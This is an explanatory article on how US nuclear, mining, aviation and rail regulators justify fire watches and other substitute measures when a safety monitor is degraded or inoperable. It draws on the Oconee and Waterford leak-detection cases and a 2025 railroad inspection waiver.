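# How safety regulators justify alternative measures when a monitoring system is degraded

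## What a degraded monitor is and why operation may continue

When a smoke detector fails in the reactor building of a US nuclear power plant, the company that runs the plant normally keeps the reactor running and sends a trained person to patrol the room, looking and smelling for fire, until technicians repair the detector. Safety regulators in other industries make similar allowances when a leak monitor, an emissions analyser or a flight recorder stops working properly. Regulators let operation continue for a time under another measure if someone can show that the measure is good enough.

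The patrol is one of the practices that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has developed since 1976. The NRC's *Compensatory and Alternative Regulatory Measures for Nuclear Power Plant Fire Protection (CARMEN-FIRE)*, a reference work that Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared in 2015, collects the history and rules of these practices.

A monitoring system, or monitor, is equipment, software or people meant to detect or record a condition that matters to safety. A smoke detector is a monitor, and so is a person on patrol. A monitor is degraded when it still works in part, but with reduced capability or less assurance that it works. For example, a detector that has missed its calibration may still respond to smoke correctly, but nobody can be sure of that. A monitor is inoperable when it cannot perform the function that the licence or rule requires.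 The NRC uses "degraded" more broadly, for any loss of quality or functional capability, including outright failure. Under either definition, a degraded monitor may still be operable.

The licensee is the organisation that holds permission to operate and must justify continuing to do so. A substitute measure is anything that replaces the lost monitoring, such as a patrol, a second instrument or a tighter operating limit. US nuclear documents call this a "compensatory measure". If the licensee uses a different measure from the one prescribed in the plant's approved fire programme, the documents call the replacement an "alternate compensatory measure". Equivalence means showing, by a stated test, that the substitute performs the lost function as well as the original did. The test has to be stated because a patrol is worse than a detector in some respects but not in others.

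### Raising an alarm and leaving evidence

Some monitors, such as smoke and leak alarms, exist to trigger a response in time to prevent or limit damage. Others exist to leave evidence. Investigators use a flight recorder to study a crash, and regulators use an emissions record to check later whether a factory kept within its limits. Many monitors do both, and a substitute may restore only one of these functions.

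The patrol is better than an automatic detector in some ways and worse in others. In a 1996 decision, which NRC quotes, the agency argued that a fire watch (its name for the person on patrol) provides more than detection. The fire watch looks for ignition sources and stray combustible material before anything burns, and can report the size, location, source and type of a fire, which an automatic detector cannot. But a person who comes by once an hour can miss a fire for most of that hour, while a detector samples the air all the time. The patrol can also leave a less detailed record. An alarm panel may store the time of every signal, whereas a patrol sheet might only show that someone saw no smoke at ten o'clock. This may be enough to protect the plant, but it would give an investigator very little help in working out when a fire began.

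A gap in a monitoring record also remains after the monitor is repaired. By contrast, if a fire detector is out for a week and no fire breaks out, the outage has done no harm and nothing more needs to be done after the repair.

The same distinction applies to software. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, with limited human involvement at each step. Its log is the stored record of what it received, did and caused. A log is primarily evidence, and it works as an alarm only if a person or a program reads it in time to step in. Evaluation tooling is the set of tasks, test environments, graders and analysis that people use to measure what an AI system can do and tends to do. This tooling can degrade much as an instrument does. A faulty grader keeps producing scores, just as an uncalibrated gauge keeps producing readings.

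### Why stopping is not the automatic answer

A failed smoke detector deprives the plant of early warning, but it does not start a fire or disable the fire doors, the hoses, the fire brigade or the pumps that cool the reactor. In some cases the failure also reduces protection. Where a detector automatically sets off a sprinkler system, NRC treats the sprinkler system as inoperable too.

Plants' own rules reflect the difference by requiring a more severe response to a loss of protection. At one plant in a sample that NRC compared, a licensee that loses both fire pumps or both water supplies has 24 hours to set up a backup. If it doesn't, operators must begin to shut the reactor down within an hour.

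Shutting down a reactor also carries risks. Operators have to change its power, temperature and pressure, then reverse those changes to restart it. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction ends, so cooling must continue. A fire in the unwatched room could therefore still do serious harm with the reactor off, and the room would still need watching.

NRC inspectors use *Operability Determinations* (2019), a chapter of the agency's manual, to review a licensee's judgement that equipment can still do its job. The contents list issued in August (NRC, 2026) still listed this edition. The chapter describes circumstances in which a licensee may ask the agency not to enforce a licence condition. These include an unnecessary transient (a disturbance of the plant's steady running), a shutdown "without a corresponding health and safety benefit", and an unexpected shutdown during severe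 weather or a pandemic, when the loss of a power station could further weaken an already strained electricity grid. These exceptions are for unforeseen and temporary breaches, and the licensee has to ask for them.

The ordinary rules also allow equipment to be out of service for short periods. Some required tests disable equipment while it is being tested. NRC allows this partly because most tests take only a small fraction of the permitted outage time, and partly because the assurance gained from testing more than makes up for the added risk. Similarly, a plant whose safety system has two trains (parallel sets of equipment, each able to do the whole job) may typically run on one train for a specified time.

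Continuing to operate still needs a justification, because the regulator granted the licence on the assumption that certain equipment works. The safety analysis behind the licence is the basis for the technical specifications, which are the licence's operating limits. These include the limiting conditions for operation. NRC's *Operability Guidance* gives their legal definition as the lowest functional capability or performance level of equipment that safe operation requires. When a reactor no longer meets one of these conditions, the licensee must shut it down or follow the remedial actions that the technical specifications permit.

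Operators and inspectors normally presume that equipment is operable. A question or concern alone does not end that presumption, but a fault that substantially affects the equipment's function does, and the licensee must then give a further basis for relying on the equipment. NRC asks for "reasonable assurance" rather than absolute assurance, but also for a "high degree of confidence", and both phrases leave much to judgement.

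Most fire detectors at US nuclear plants are no longer covered by the technical specifications. In 1986 the NRC began letting licensees move most fire protection requirements into documents that the licensees control. The duty to compensate for a fault moved with them. When the NRC reviewed a sample of the resulting programmes, it found no significant change in the measures they prescribed.

### Browns Ferry and defence in depth

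Until 1975, federal fire rules for nuclear plants set only broad objectives. A plant's fire protection generally passed if it met local and industrial fire codes and the insurance underwriter rated it acceptable, so reactors had much the same protection as power stations that burned coal or oil.

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant near Decatur, Alabama, was using a lit candle to check for air leaks. According to an NRC brochure on the accident, the flame ignited a temporary polyurethane seal where cables passed through a wall. The fire spread into the cables and badly damaged the Unit 1 reactor building and the cable spreading room, directly below the control room shared by Units 1 and 2. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, reports that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems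 and most of Unit 2's.

Four days later NRC, which had begun work only that January, set up a Special Review Group to recommend changes to its fire policies, procedures and technical requirements. The group's report, *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, February 1976), aimed at "an acceptable degree of protection from fires" and did not consider every listed improvement necessary at every plant. It favored a balanced approach that took account of each plant's design and construction. It also noted that Browns Ferry's construction permit dated from 1966 and was based on what was known then, which left out many things that had since become evident.

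One of the group's recommendations was that when crews disable fire protection for maintenance, temporary measures must protect the area it covered. NRC's compensatory measures are based on that recommendation and now cover faults as well as planned work. In its 1976 guidelines, the agency listed fire watches, temporary fire barriers, temporary hose connections, backup suppression equipment and tighter control of combustible materials. The standard technical specifications of about 1978 gave the licensee one hour after discovering a fault to put its measure in place.

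Behind all this lies defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to harm. For fire at a nuclear plant, the layers are as follows:

- preventing fires from starting;
- detecting, controlling and extinguishing quickly those that do start;
- protecting the equipment that shuts the reactor down, so that it still works if a fire is not put out promptly.

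No layer is perfect, but according to the NRC, strengthening one can compensate "in some measure" for weaknesses in the others. When a smoke detector fails and weakens the detection layer, the licensee can add another kind of detection, such as the patrol. It can also strengthen prevention by clearing combustible material out of the room and forbidding welding there, since a room in which very little can burn depends less on its detector.

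The Browns Ferry fire is the best reason to take the qualification "in some measure" seriously. The fire damaged the cables of safety systems and of their backups, and Lochbaum concludes that a common cause can defeat several barriers at once. Layers that depend on the same bundle of cables are not independent, even if the design documents describe them that way. NRC accepts a related limit on fire watches. A fire watch helps to prevent fires and catch them early, but it does not protect shutdown equipment from a fire that spreads out of control, so it is typically not enough on its own where the fault threatens the plant's ability to shut down safely.

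### Equivalent, adequate, or tolerable for a time

A licensee who tells a regulator that the patrol makes up for the detector could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The strongest justification is that the patrol is equivalent to the monitor it replaces. The licensee has to show, by a stated test, that the patrol performs the lost function as well as the original monitor did. If the test is speed of detection, hardly any hourly patrol will pass.

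A more modest claim is that the patrol is worse than the detector but adequate. The patrol is then judged against the level of safety that the rules require, which the original equipment may have comfortably exceeded. The NRC applies the same reasoning to degraded equipment generally. A component can remain operable even if it has become more likely to fail, as long as there is still reasonable assurance that it will do its job.

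Finally, the licensee may concede that the patrol would be unacceptable permanently but argue that it is tolerable for a short time. The same argument applies to a plant running on one train out of two. The plant temporarily lacks the redundancy in its design, but it may continue operating because the exposure is brief. The time limit is part of this justification, so the licensee needs a new argument once the limit expires.

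NRC's fire rules mostly rest on the claim about time, that a compensatory measure is only temporary. The agency says such a measure is no permanent replacement for a requirement, and it expects the repair at the first available opportunity, typically within 18 months. There would be less reason to press for the repair if the patrol were as good as the detector, though NRC's statement that the measure is meant to "offset" the reduction in fire safety can sound as if the plant ends up no worse off. Some plants nevertheless relied on compensatory measures for years. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that NRC address the extended use of these measures, chiefly fire watches, in place of repairs.

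When a licensee proposes an alternate compensatory measure, NRC expects it to compare the proposal with the measure that the approved programme prescribes. Suppose the programme prescribes a fire watch for a failed detector, and the licensee would rather install a camera that recognises smoke. The proposal passes this comparison if the camera does as well as the fire watch, but the comparison does not show how well either substitutes for the detector. NRC separately requires the licensee to show that the plant could still shut down safely during a fire, and matching the fire watch is not enough to show this.

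## Deciding whether the monitor still does its job

Before a licensee chooses a substitute, someone has to decide whether the monitor needs one. A monitor can have power, display readings and pass its routine test but still be unable to detect what the licence requires. At US nuclear plants, the formal way to decide is an operability determination, a decision on whether there is reasonable assurance that the equipment can perform its specified safety function.

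Licensees make these determinations for equipment in the technical specifications, which includes the monitors that detect leaks of reactor coolant. For other equipment, such as most fire detectors, they use a "functionality assessment" to answer a similar question, but they may match the depth of the work to the equipment's importance for safety. NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026) explains how inspectors should check both kinds of judgement.

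NRC's August 2026 list still included the 2019 guidance on operability determinations. The agency revised the inspection procedure in May 2026, but only to add checks on plant modifications.

### The operability determination

The process starts when someone finds a condition that might affect the equipment. Operators look for such conditions on their rounds, in log readings and alarms, and through surveillances, the periodic tests that the technical specifications require. The licensee then asks whether the condition has more than a trivial effect on the specified safety function, or would have one during the accident the equipment is needed for. If not, the licensee continues to presume that the equipment is operable and handles the fault through its ordinary repair programme. Otherwise, the presumption no longer holds and the licensee begins an operability determination. If the equipment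 is obviously inoperable because it has lost power or failed a required test, the licensee declares it inoperable without a determination.

The NRC gives the example of a bearing that runs hot during a test of an emergency diesel generator. The operator in charge may decide that the presumption still holds. An inspector who disagrees needs credible technical evidence that the licensee has not considered, such as a rising trend in earlier readings or a manufacturer's temperature limit below the alarm point.

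The specified safety function is the one in the plant's licensing basis, meaning the rules, licence conditions and design information that apply to that plant. Losing some other function does not make the equipment inoperable, but losing necessary support does. The support a component needs can change with the season. For example, it may need ventilation in summer but not in winter.

The licensee must also assume that the accident happens. It cannot call a leak monitor operable just because leaks are rare, since the requirement is about what the monitor does when there is a leak. The NRC therefore does not accept probabilities as evidence of operability, though it accepts them as a guide to how urgently the licensee should act.

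A senior reactor operator on the shift decides whether the monitor still does its job. Engineers may prepare the case, using analysis, a full or partial test, operating experience or engineering judgement, but the operator has to approve it. The written record must let someone who knows the technical field follow the reasoning.

NRC sets no fixed deadline in hours for this decision. Its 2019 rewrite of the guidance dropped the earlier categories of "immediate" and "prompt" determinations, according to NRC's *Change Notice 19-032* (2019), and NRC now asks the licensee to assess the condition "without undue delay". The operator may decide on limited information if it is enough for reasonable assurance. Otherwise the licensee collects any information that could change the decision and then decides promptly. Throughout this process, the equipment is considered either operable or inoperable, with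 no third status.

As soon as a licensee recognises that test results for a pump or valve have reached the level that calls for action, NRC requires it to declare the component inoperable. That also starts the completion time, the period within which the licensee must finish a prescribed action or repair. The industry's test code allows time for analysing results, but NRC does not accept this as a reason to delay the declaration. The licensee may recalibrate its test instruments and repeat the test only after the declaration. Testers may stop a test to fix an instrument that is obviously malfunctioning, but the licensee must attribute unexplained odd data to the pump or valve. It may not simply repeat a failed test until the equipment passes.

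These rules do not cover radiation monitors or smoke detectors, but the same reasoning applies to them. If an investigation postponed the declaration, a licensee with a puzzling fault could operate longer without a substitute than one with a simple fault.

If the equipment is operable, the plant keeps running and the licensee repairs the fault in due course. A compensatory measure can support a finding of operability by restoring lost margin or by giving warning before the equipment gets worse. In some cases, it can make inoperable equipment operable again. If the equipment is inoperable, the licensee must take the actions in the technical specifications. At the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, for instance, NRC's *RCS Leakage Detection Instrumentation* allows 30 days to restore an inoperable radioactivity monitor, with air samples every 12 hours in the meantime. If new information undermines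 a finding of operability, the licensee must reverse it.

Inspectors review a sample of these decisions each year, and the sample includes at least 13 decisions at most sites with one reactor. The NRC tells inspectors to check that the licensee has looked beyond the most prominent symptoms of the fault.

### Turning a complaint into a testable statement

A shift operator can't base a decision on the statement "the monitor is unreliable" because it could refer to several faults, each of which needs its own test. The monitor may miss small leaks, react too late, work only at full power, often be out of service, or raise so many false alarms that people have stopped responding.

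The table below does this for a coolant leak monitor that must raise an alarm within one hour of a leak of one gallon per minute. The requirement applies in Modes 1 to 4, which range from full power to a reactor that is shut down but still hot.

| Complaint | Property | Statement to test |
|---|---|---|
| "It misses small leaks" | Sensitivity | A leak of one gallon per minute sets off the alarm |
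| "It reacts too late" | Response time | The alarm sounds within one hour of the start of the leak |
| "It only works at full power" | Coverage | Both statements hold throughout Modes 1 to 4 |
| "It is always down" | Availability | The monitor is in service whenever the reactor is in one of those modes, apart from recorded outages |
| "It cries wolf" | False alarms | With no leak, the alarm sounds no more often than a stated rate |

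The properties affect one another. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but a leak then takes longer to set off the alarm, so fixing the last complaint in the table can cause the second. One successful trial is weak evidence because the monitor has to respond every time. Measuring how often it responds takes repeated trials or a statistical comparison with a better instrument.

### The particulate monitor at Oconee

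Each of the three reactors at Oconee Nuclear Station in South Carolina has a monitor called RIA-47, which measures radioactive particles in the air of the reactor building. Reactor coolant carries some radioactivity, so a leak raises the count. When the count passes a set level, an alarm sounds in the control room. NRC already included airborne particles among the signs of a leak in its 1973 guide to leak detection.

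In 2003 and 2004 the NRC allowed Oconee to apply a "leak before break" analysis to a section of emergency cooling pipe. This analysis assumes that a cracked pipe will leak noticeably well before it breaks, so it is useful only if someone notices the leak. The approval therefore made the ability to detect a leak of one gallon per minute within one hour part of Oconee's licensing basis.

On 12 January 2011 the plant's owner, Duke Energy, concluded that RIA-47 might not consistently do this. Batson (2013) gives two reasons in *Licensee Event Report 269/2011-04, Revision 1*. One is that the coolant had become cleaner since the plant opened, because fuel had become less prone to defects and crews had got better at cleaning the coolant during refuelling. A gallon of leaked coolant therefore carried less radioactivity, and the count rose more slowly.

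The other reason was the way staff set the alarm. They looked through the monitor's past readings, took the highest peak (leaving out spikes and abnormal readings), and added 277 counts, the rise they had calculated for one hour of a one-gallon-per-minute leak. So:

- alarm level = highest past background + 277
- reading after one hour of the leak = current background + 277

The reading reaches the alarm level within the hour only if the background is as high as its past peak. Suppose, with invented figures, that the peak was 500 counts and the background today is 300. The alarm is set at 777, but an hour into the leak the reading is only 577. If the count keeps rising at the same rate, the alarm sounds about an hour and three-quarters after the leak begins. Cleaner coolant would delay it further.

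The gap was widest during start-up, at low power and in hot shutdown, when the coolant is least radioactive and RIA-47 would not normally have detected the leak within the hour.

The instrument looked fine because it was running and its detector had the sensitivity that staff believed the rule required. According to the plant's explanatory notes to the technical specifications, radioactivity would be low for a few weeks after an initial start-up, but the notes gave no response time. Staff concluded that a sensitive enough detector met the requirement even when the alarm would come late. Better fuel was also part of the cause, and few people would think to recheck a leak monitor after the fuel had improved.

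Everyone expected the alarm to stay silent, and on a day without a leak, an alarm that would sound too late is as quiet as one that works. This is a silent failure, a fault that leaves the monitor's everyday output looking normal. Years without an alarm could not have revealed the fault, so it would have been a mistake to treat them as proof that the monitor worked. The NRC does let a licensee cite the absence of symptoms as evidence that equipment is operable, but that argument holds only if the fault would have produced symptoms.

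There had been earlier warnings, and NRC's list of *Information Notices* for 2005 includes one from August titled "Nonconservatism in Leakage Detection Sensitivity". In March 2006 Oconee's staff recorded a similar problem with RIA-47, but their corrections did not fully resolve it. Other plants had meanwhile changed their technical specifications to stop requiring a particulate monitor during start-up and hot shutdown. By October 2009 the change was becoming routine enough for NRC's *Notice of Opportunity for Public Comment on the Proposed Model Safety Evaluation* (2009) to offer a standard evaluation of revised requirements for leak instruments at pressurised water reactors, the type at Oconee. Batson does not say what finally led Duke to discover the problem in January 2011.

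On 4 April 2011, twelve weeks after the discovery, Duke's reviewers decided that the fault had existed for more than three years and that they had to report it to the NRC. The 2006 record suggests that it had existed for nearly five years, if not longer.

Duke changed the way it set the alarm, which solved the problem at steady full power, where the reactors spend most of their time. In the other conditions RIA-47 could still take an hour or longer. Duke classed the monitor as "Operable but Nonconforming" while it considered a modification or a licence amendment. This classification is hard to reconcile with a specification that requires the monitor to be operable in all four modes. Batson refers to a separate determination for the reasoning.

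Batson makes a stronger case that the fault had minimal safety significance. Operators had other ways to find a leak, since they formally checked the level in the building's sump three times a shift and calculated the coolant leak rate once a day. The sump holds 15 gallons per inch of depth, so a leak of one gallon per minute would raise the level by four inches in an hour, though the leak would emerge as steam and nobody knew how long that would take to condense and drain. The pipe analysis also left a wide margin, since it showed no chance of sudden failure from a crack leaking ten gallons a minute. This evidence bears on how much harm the fault could have done, but RIA-47 still could not raise the alarm on time.

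### Testing the device or testing the function

The monitors at Waterford 3 in Louisiana were tested regularly, but the problem was with the test itself. The plant had six flow switches in the drain lines of the air coolers inside containment, the sealed building around the reactor. A coolant leak adds moisture to the air, the coolers condense it, and the extra water should trip a switch. The switches had to detect a leak of one gallon per minute.

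For years technicians had tested the switches by sending some water down the drain line and checking that the switch tripped. According to *Licensee Event Report 2005-002-00* (Murillo, 2005), nobody had ever specified how much water to use. When testers used exactly one gallon per minute on 25 May 2005, five of the six switches did not respond. On 9 June engineers concluded that none of the six would have done its job at the settings the testers had found. The switches could detect larger leaks, but the least sensitive needed a flow of 4.4 gallons per minute.

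The old test showed that water could trip the switch, but testing the function meant reproducing the smallest leak the switch had to detect. The original test procedure omitted that minimum, although it had been part of the plant's licensing basis from the beginning, and staff did not know about the requirement. A similar mistake can hide a fault in the alarm itself. In October 2005, the NRC issued a notice about test procedures that had failed to detect inoperable horns meant to warn workers of an accidental nuclear chain reaction.

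NRC prefers tests under the conditions in which the equipment would have to work. Where that would be unsafe, it accepts a test under other conditions, with a pass mark extrapolated to the real ones. A drain can be tested by pouring water into it, but Oconee could not safely release radioactive coolant into a reactor building to test RIA-47, so it had to rely on a calculation. Such a calculation needs the same periodic checking as the instrument, because the conditions it assumes can change.

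### Reviewing past decisions that relied on the monitor

Besides repairing the monitor, the licensee must work out how the fault affected earlier decisions. US rules require a written report within 60 days when a plant has operated in a condition that its technical specifications prohibit. To know whether this happened, the licensee needs to establish when the fault began and when the plant was relying on the monitor.

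The natural starting point for a review of past operation is the last test that demonstrated the required function, since the monitor may have been faulty at any time after that. At Waterford there was no such test. Staff searched the station log from 9 June 2002, three years before the engineers' conclusion. For the period up to August 2004, they found several times when another leak detection system was out of service and the plant was counting on the flow switches to meet the rules. At those times the plant had one fewer adequate system than its operators believed.

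An August 2004 licence amendment changed the rules to require one working flow switch. Without one, the plant had to check the particulate monitor every 8 hours, calculate the coolant inventory every 24 hours, or shut down. Nobody knew that the switches were inoperable, so the plant did none of these during some periods before the April 2005 outage.

The reviewer also has to decide which past readings still count as evidence, because a fault of this kind does not affect them all equally. An alarm from an insensitive switch is still evidence that water was flowing. The absence of an alarm at Waterford could help to rule out a leak of ten gallons per minute, but it was no evidence against a leak of one gallon per minute. For small leaks, the reviewer has to find a record that does not depend on the switch.

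Waterford's staff could detect leaks from the coolant inventory, which they calculated at least every 72 hours and which could reveal leaks well below one gallon per minute. Murillo also reports that at least one of the required detection systems was always operable, and calls the safety significance negligible. The inventory records can support the claim that no small leak went on for long, but they can't show that operators would have learned of one promptly, because a leak that began just after one calculation could have continued for three days before the next.

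The review should also cover other monitors that may share the fault. After the discovery at Oconee, Duke checked the alarm settings of its other radiation monitors and found possible errors in the settings of several monitors on liquid and gas discharges. The settings for the service water and turbine building sump discharge monitors needed a new basis.

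## Finding the legal route and the standard it sets

A licensee with an inoperable monitor needs legal authority to keep operating, and the source of that authority decides what the licensee must prove. The United States has four main routes, in rising order of involvement by the regulator:

- following an action already written into the rule or licence;
- changing the prescribed measure under a licence condition and keeping the evaluation for inspectors;
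- applying for an amendment, alternative, waiver or exemption;
- asking the regulator not to enforce a requirement for a short time.

None of these routes removes the duty to repair the monitor. NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Resolution of Degraded and Nonconforming Conditions* (2001), draft guidance for inspectors, counted the time for repair from the discovery of the fault, not from the day the licensee reported it. The agency expected the licensee to justify explicitly delaying any repair beyond the next refuelling outage. If a fault might pose an immediate threat to the public, the licensee had to put the plant in a safe condition.

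### Following an action already in the licence

The technical specifications list many possible faults, each with an action and a completion time. NRC approved these in advance, so the licensee doesn't have to file for permission when a fault occurs. The shift operator identifies the fault, takes the action and records it. Brunswick, for example, takes air samples when its radioactivity monitor fails. The licensee only has to be able to show that the fault matched one in the specifications and that staff completed the action on time.

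The drawback is that the text leaves little room for judgement. If Brunswick's laboratory were short of staff, the licensee could not switch from two samples a day to one without NRC approval, however good its argument that a daily sample would be safe.

### Changing the measure without asking first

Fire protection is more flexible because most licensees have adopted a standard licence condition from 1986. It lets a licensee change its approved fire programme without asking NRC, but only if the change "would not adversely affect the ability to achieve and maintain safe shutdown" in a fire.

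NRC's *Compensatory Measures to Satisfy the Fire Protection Program Requirements* (2005), issued as Regulatory Issue Summary 2005-07, explains how to use the condition for substitute measures. Fire programmes typically prescribe an hourly fire watch for a degraded fire barrier, and a continuous watch with backup equipment for an inoperable suppression system. NRC acknowledged that a fire watch may not be the most effective measure. A licensee might do better with a temporary barrier or detector, tighter administrative controls, or an interim plan for shutting down the reactor that includes manual steps.

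The licensee must write an evaluation of how its proposal would affect the fire programme and how adequate it is compared with the prescribed measure. The evaluation must also demonstrate that the proposal meets the shutdown test in the licence condition. NRC asks it to take account of:

- the location, quantity and type of combustible material in the area;
- the ignition sources there and how likely they are to start a fire;
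- the area's automatic detection and suppression;
- the means of fighting a fire by hand;
- the probability of human error, where people's actions matter.

Suppose a smoke detector fails in a room full of electrical switchgear. The programme requires an hourly patrol, and the licensee would rather have someone watch the room continuously by camera. This would shorten the time a fire could go unseen, but the person watching couldn't smell hot insulation and might not see a can of solvent left behind a cabinet.

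The risk factors help decide how much these differences matter. If the most likely fire would start in the switchgear and spread to the cables above, seeing it earlier is valuable. If the main hazard is solvent that maintenance crews bring in, the camera may be a poor substitute for the detector unless the licensee also bans solvent from the room. If the sprinklers relied on the failed detector to trigger them, the room could have lost its automatic suppression too. Early warning is worth less if the fire brigade takes a long time to arrive. The evaluation also has to cover how often a person watching an unchanging picture would miss the first smoke. If the cables for both trains of shutdown equipment run through this room, the licensee may also have to add a temporary barrier.

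The change must also comply with NRC's General Design Criteria (its basic design requirements for reactors) and with the federal rule on fire protection plans. The licensee keeps the evaluation as a record and can start using the new measure immediately. But NRC may inspect the change later, and if the licensee's conclusion was wrong, the licensee has been in breach of its licence since the day it made the change.

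The condition does not define how large an effect must be to count as adverse. Because the licensee changes the approved programme itself, a later proposal may be compared with the changed measure instead of the original one. Several slightly generous evaluations could then leave the plant with much weaker protection than NRC first approved. A careful licensee would include the original measure in every later comparison, although NRC does not ask for this in its summary.

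A licensee without the standard condition may have to submit its change to NRC for approval. If the technical specifications prescribe the measure, the licensee needs a licence amendment.

### Applying for permission

A licensee that applies for permission must justify its request, and the regulator decides whether to grant it. An amendment changes the licence. An alternative replaces a method or standard that a regulation prescribes, while a waiver or exemption releases an organisation from a requirement, usually with conditions. To grant an exemption, the NRC must find that it poses no undue risk to public health and safety and that special circumstances justify it.

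The rule on alternatives is 10 CFR 50.55a(z). The July 2026 text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the decision to the director of NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation. The licensee must submit its proposal and receive authorisation before using it. It can pass in either of two ways, by demonstrating that:

- the alternative would provide an acceptable level of quality and safety; or
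- compliance would cause hardship or unusual difficulty "without a compensating increase in the level of quality and safety".

These alternatives cover only the engineering codes and standards in the same section of the regulations, which include the rules for inspecting welds and testing pumps and valves, and the standards for the protection systems that shut down a reactor. A licensee could not use the rule to change the response that its technical specifications prescribe for a failed leak monitor.

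According to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*, an NRC rule that took effect on 29 April 2026 removed the need for an environmental assessment for many routine approvals, including alternatives under 50.55a and exemptions or amendments related to fire protection. The rule did not change what the licensee has to prove.

An application is still a poor way to deal with a sudden fault, because the existing requirement applies until the regulator decides. US railroad rules give the regulator nine months to decide on a waiver request, but FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reported that several had been pending for more than 18 to 24 months.

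### Asking for enforcement discretion

Suppose a reactor must begin shutting down at noon, when a monitor's completion time ends, but technicians need until evening to install and test a new part. There is no time for an ordinary licence amendment. The licensee can ask the NRC not to enforce the requirement for those few hours.

Under NRC's enforcement policy, the licensee must justify the request in writing, or orally if time is short, with a written version to follow. The justification must explain the safety basis, including any compensatory measures. NRC staff may agree only if they are clearly satisfied that the request is consistent with protecting public health and safety. The reactor can keep running past the deadline only if the staff agree before then.

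Unlike an exemption, enforcement discretion leaves the requirement in force, so the licensee is still in breach. The NRC can also take action over any violation that led to the problem. Discretion is therefore useful for finishing a repair already under way, but a licensee that wants to keep a substitute measure has to apply for an amendment.

### Comparing the legal tests

The NRC's tests can be compared with those in US mining, aviation and rail. Section 101(c) of the Mine Act lets a mine operator or the miners' representative ask the Secretary of Labor to modify a safety standard for a particular mine. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve an aircraft design that doesn't meet every airworthiness provision. In rail, the test applies to waivers of federal track safety rules.

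| Rule | Who decides | What the applicant must show | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC fire licence condition | The licensee, subject to inspection | No adverse effect on the ability to achieve and maintain safe shutdown in a fire | The approved fire programme |
| 10 CFR 50.55a(z)(1) | NRC | An acceptable level of quality and safety | An acceptable level, which may be lower than the original |
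| 10 CFR 50.55a(z)(2) | NRC | Hardship or unusual difficulty without a compensating increase in quality and safety | What compliance would add |
| Mine Act, section 101(c) | Secretary of Labor | The alternative will "at all times guarantee no less than the same measure of protection", or the standard would make miners less safe | Protection under the standard at that mine |
| Aviation, equivalent level of safety | FAA | Other factors compensate for the unmet provision and provide an equivalent level of safety | Safety with the provision met |
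| Railroad waiver | Federal Railroad Administration | The waiver is "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety" | None fixed |

We can see how much the wording matters by applying each test to the same proposal, in which a worker takes hourly gas readings in place of a continuous monitor.

The Mine Act's main test would be very hard to pass. It applies "at all times", so the operator could not rely on average protection and would have to account for the 59 minutes between readings. The act also allows a departure when following the standard would reduce safety, for instance if servicing the monitor exposed workers to a worse danger than the gas.

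Under the aviation test, the operator could offset the weaker monitoring with another improvement, such as stronger ventilation, if the result was equally safe. The FAA applies this test to aircraft designs, but an airline whose flight recorder breaks in service normally relies on a list of permitted faults that the regulator has already approved.

NRC's "acceptable level" test would allow the hourly readings even if they were worse than the monitor, as long as gas could build up only slowly. The Mine Act's main test would not allow a substitute just because it is adequate. The hardship test is the only one in the table that expressly considers the difficulty of complying. It could allow the hourly readings if a new monitor would be very hard to install and would add little protection.

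The fire condition is the only test the licensee can apply without first getting a regulator's decision. It is also the narrowest, because it covers a single outcome. In the mine, a comparable test might cover only whether everyone could still get out safely.

The railroad test could allow the hourly readings as a limited trial, because a regulator can count the value of the data as part of the public interest. The test does not require the substitute to match the original. None of these tests specifies how to measure performance, unlike the US rule on emissions monitors, which requires an alternative to have the same or better precision, reliability, accessibility and timeliness.

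### The 2025 railroad waiver

On 5 December 2025 the railroad regulator ruled on whether automated equipment could replace some human inspections. The existing inspections still worked, but the railroads preferred the automated equipment and had to justify the substitution under the waiver test.

Federal rules require inspectors to examine most main-line track visually twice a week. Railroads also use track geometry measurement systems, instruments on a rail vehicle that measure features such as the alignment of the rails and the distance between them. Railroads can use these systems as much as they like, but they need a waiver to do fewer visual inspections.

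BNSF Railway had been seeking wider permission for years. *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* (Stephens, 2024) reports company figures showing that its inspectors found 4,796 geometry defects over 39.2 million miles, while its geometry cars found 64,657 over 97% fewer miles, or several hundred times as many per mile. The figures are strong evidence on geometry, but they don't cover the other things inspectors look for. The track workers' union accepted that the cars found more defects but objected that visual inspection also covers drainage, vegetation, the roadbed, joint bars and switches.

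The regulator refused BNSF's request in March 2022. It later gave a federal appeals court three reasons: an advisory committee was the better place to settle the matter, BNSF had not shown that a wider waiver would improve safety, and its use of the existing waiver did not justify an expansion. The second reason seems to set a higher bar than the legal test, which requires a waiver to be consistent with safety but not to improve it. In June 2024 the court rejected all three reasons and ordered the regulator to allow the expansion, which shows that a regulator needs good reasons to refuse a request even when a loosely worded test gives it room to approve one.

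In April 2025 the industry's trade association, the Association of American Railroads, asked for a waiver for its members. It proposed cutting visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month and adding monthly geometry inspections. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request. It allowed one visual inspection a week and opened the waiver to other railroads, including commuter lines. It also kept or tightened several limits:

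- A railroad must measure the geometry of the main track and sidings covered by the waiver at least monthly.
- It must protect trains from an ordinary geometry defect within 24 hours of notification and from a more serious one at once. The association had proposed 72 and 48 hours to remedy them.
- It must keep ordinary defects at or below 2.0 per 100 miles tested and serious ones at or below 0.1.
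- If it exceeds either limit, it must go back to the normal visual inspections from the next inspection week until it meets both limits again. The association had wanted to allow two consecutive months above the limits first.

An ordinary defect here requires trains to slow down by at least one speed class, and a serious defect by two or more. The regulator counts the notification deadline from the time a qualified person reviews and validates the data. A slow review would delay that deadline, so the waiver also requires railroads to review data promptly.

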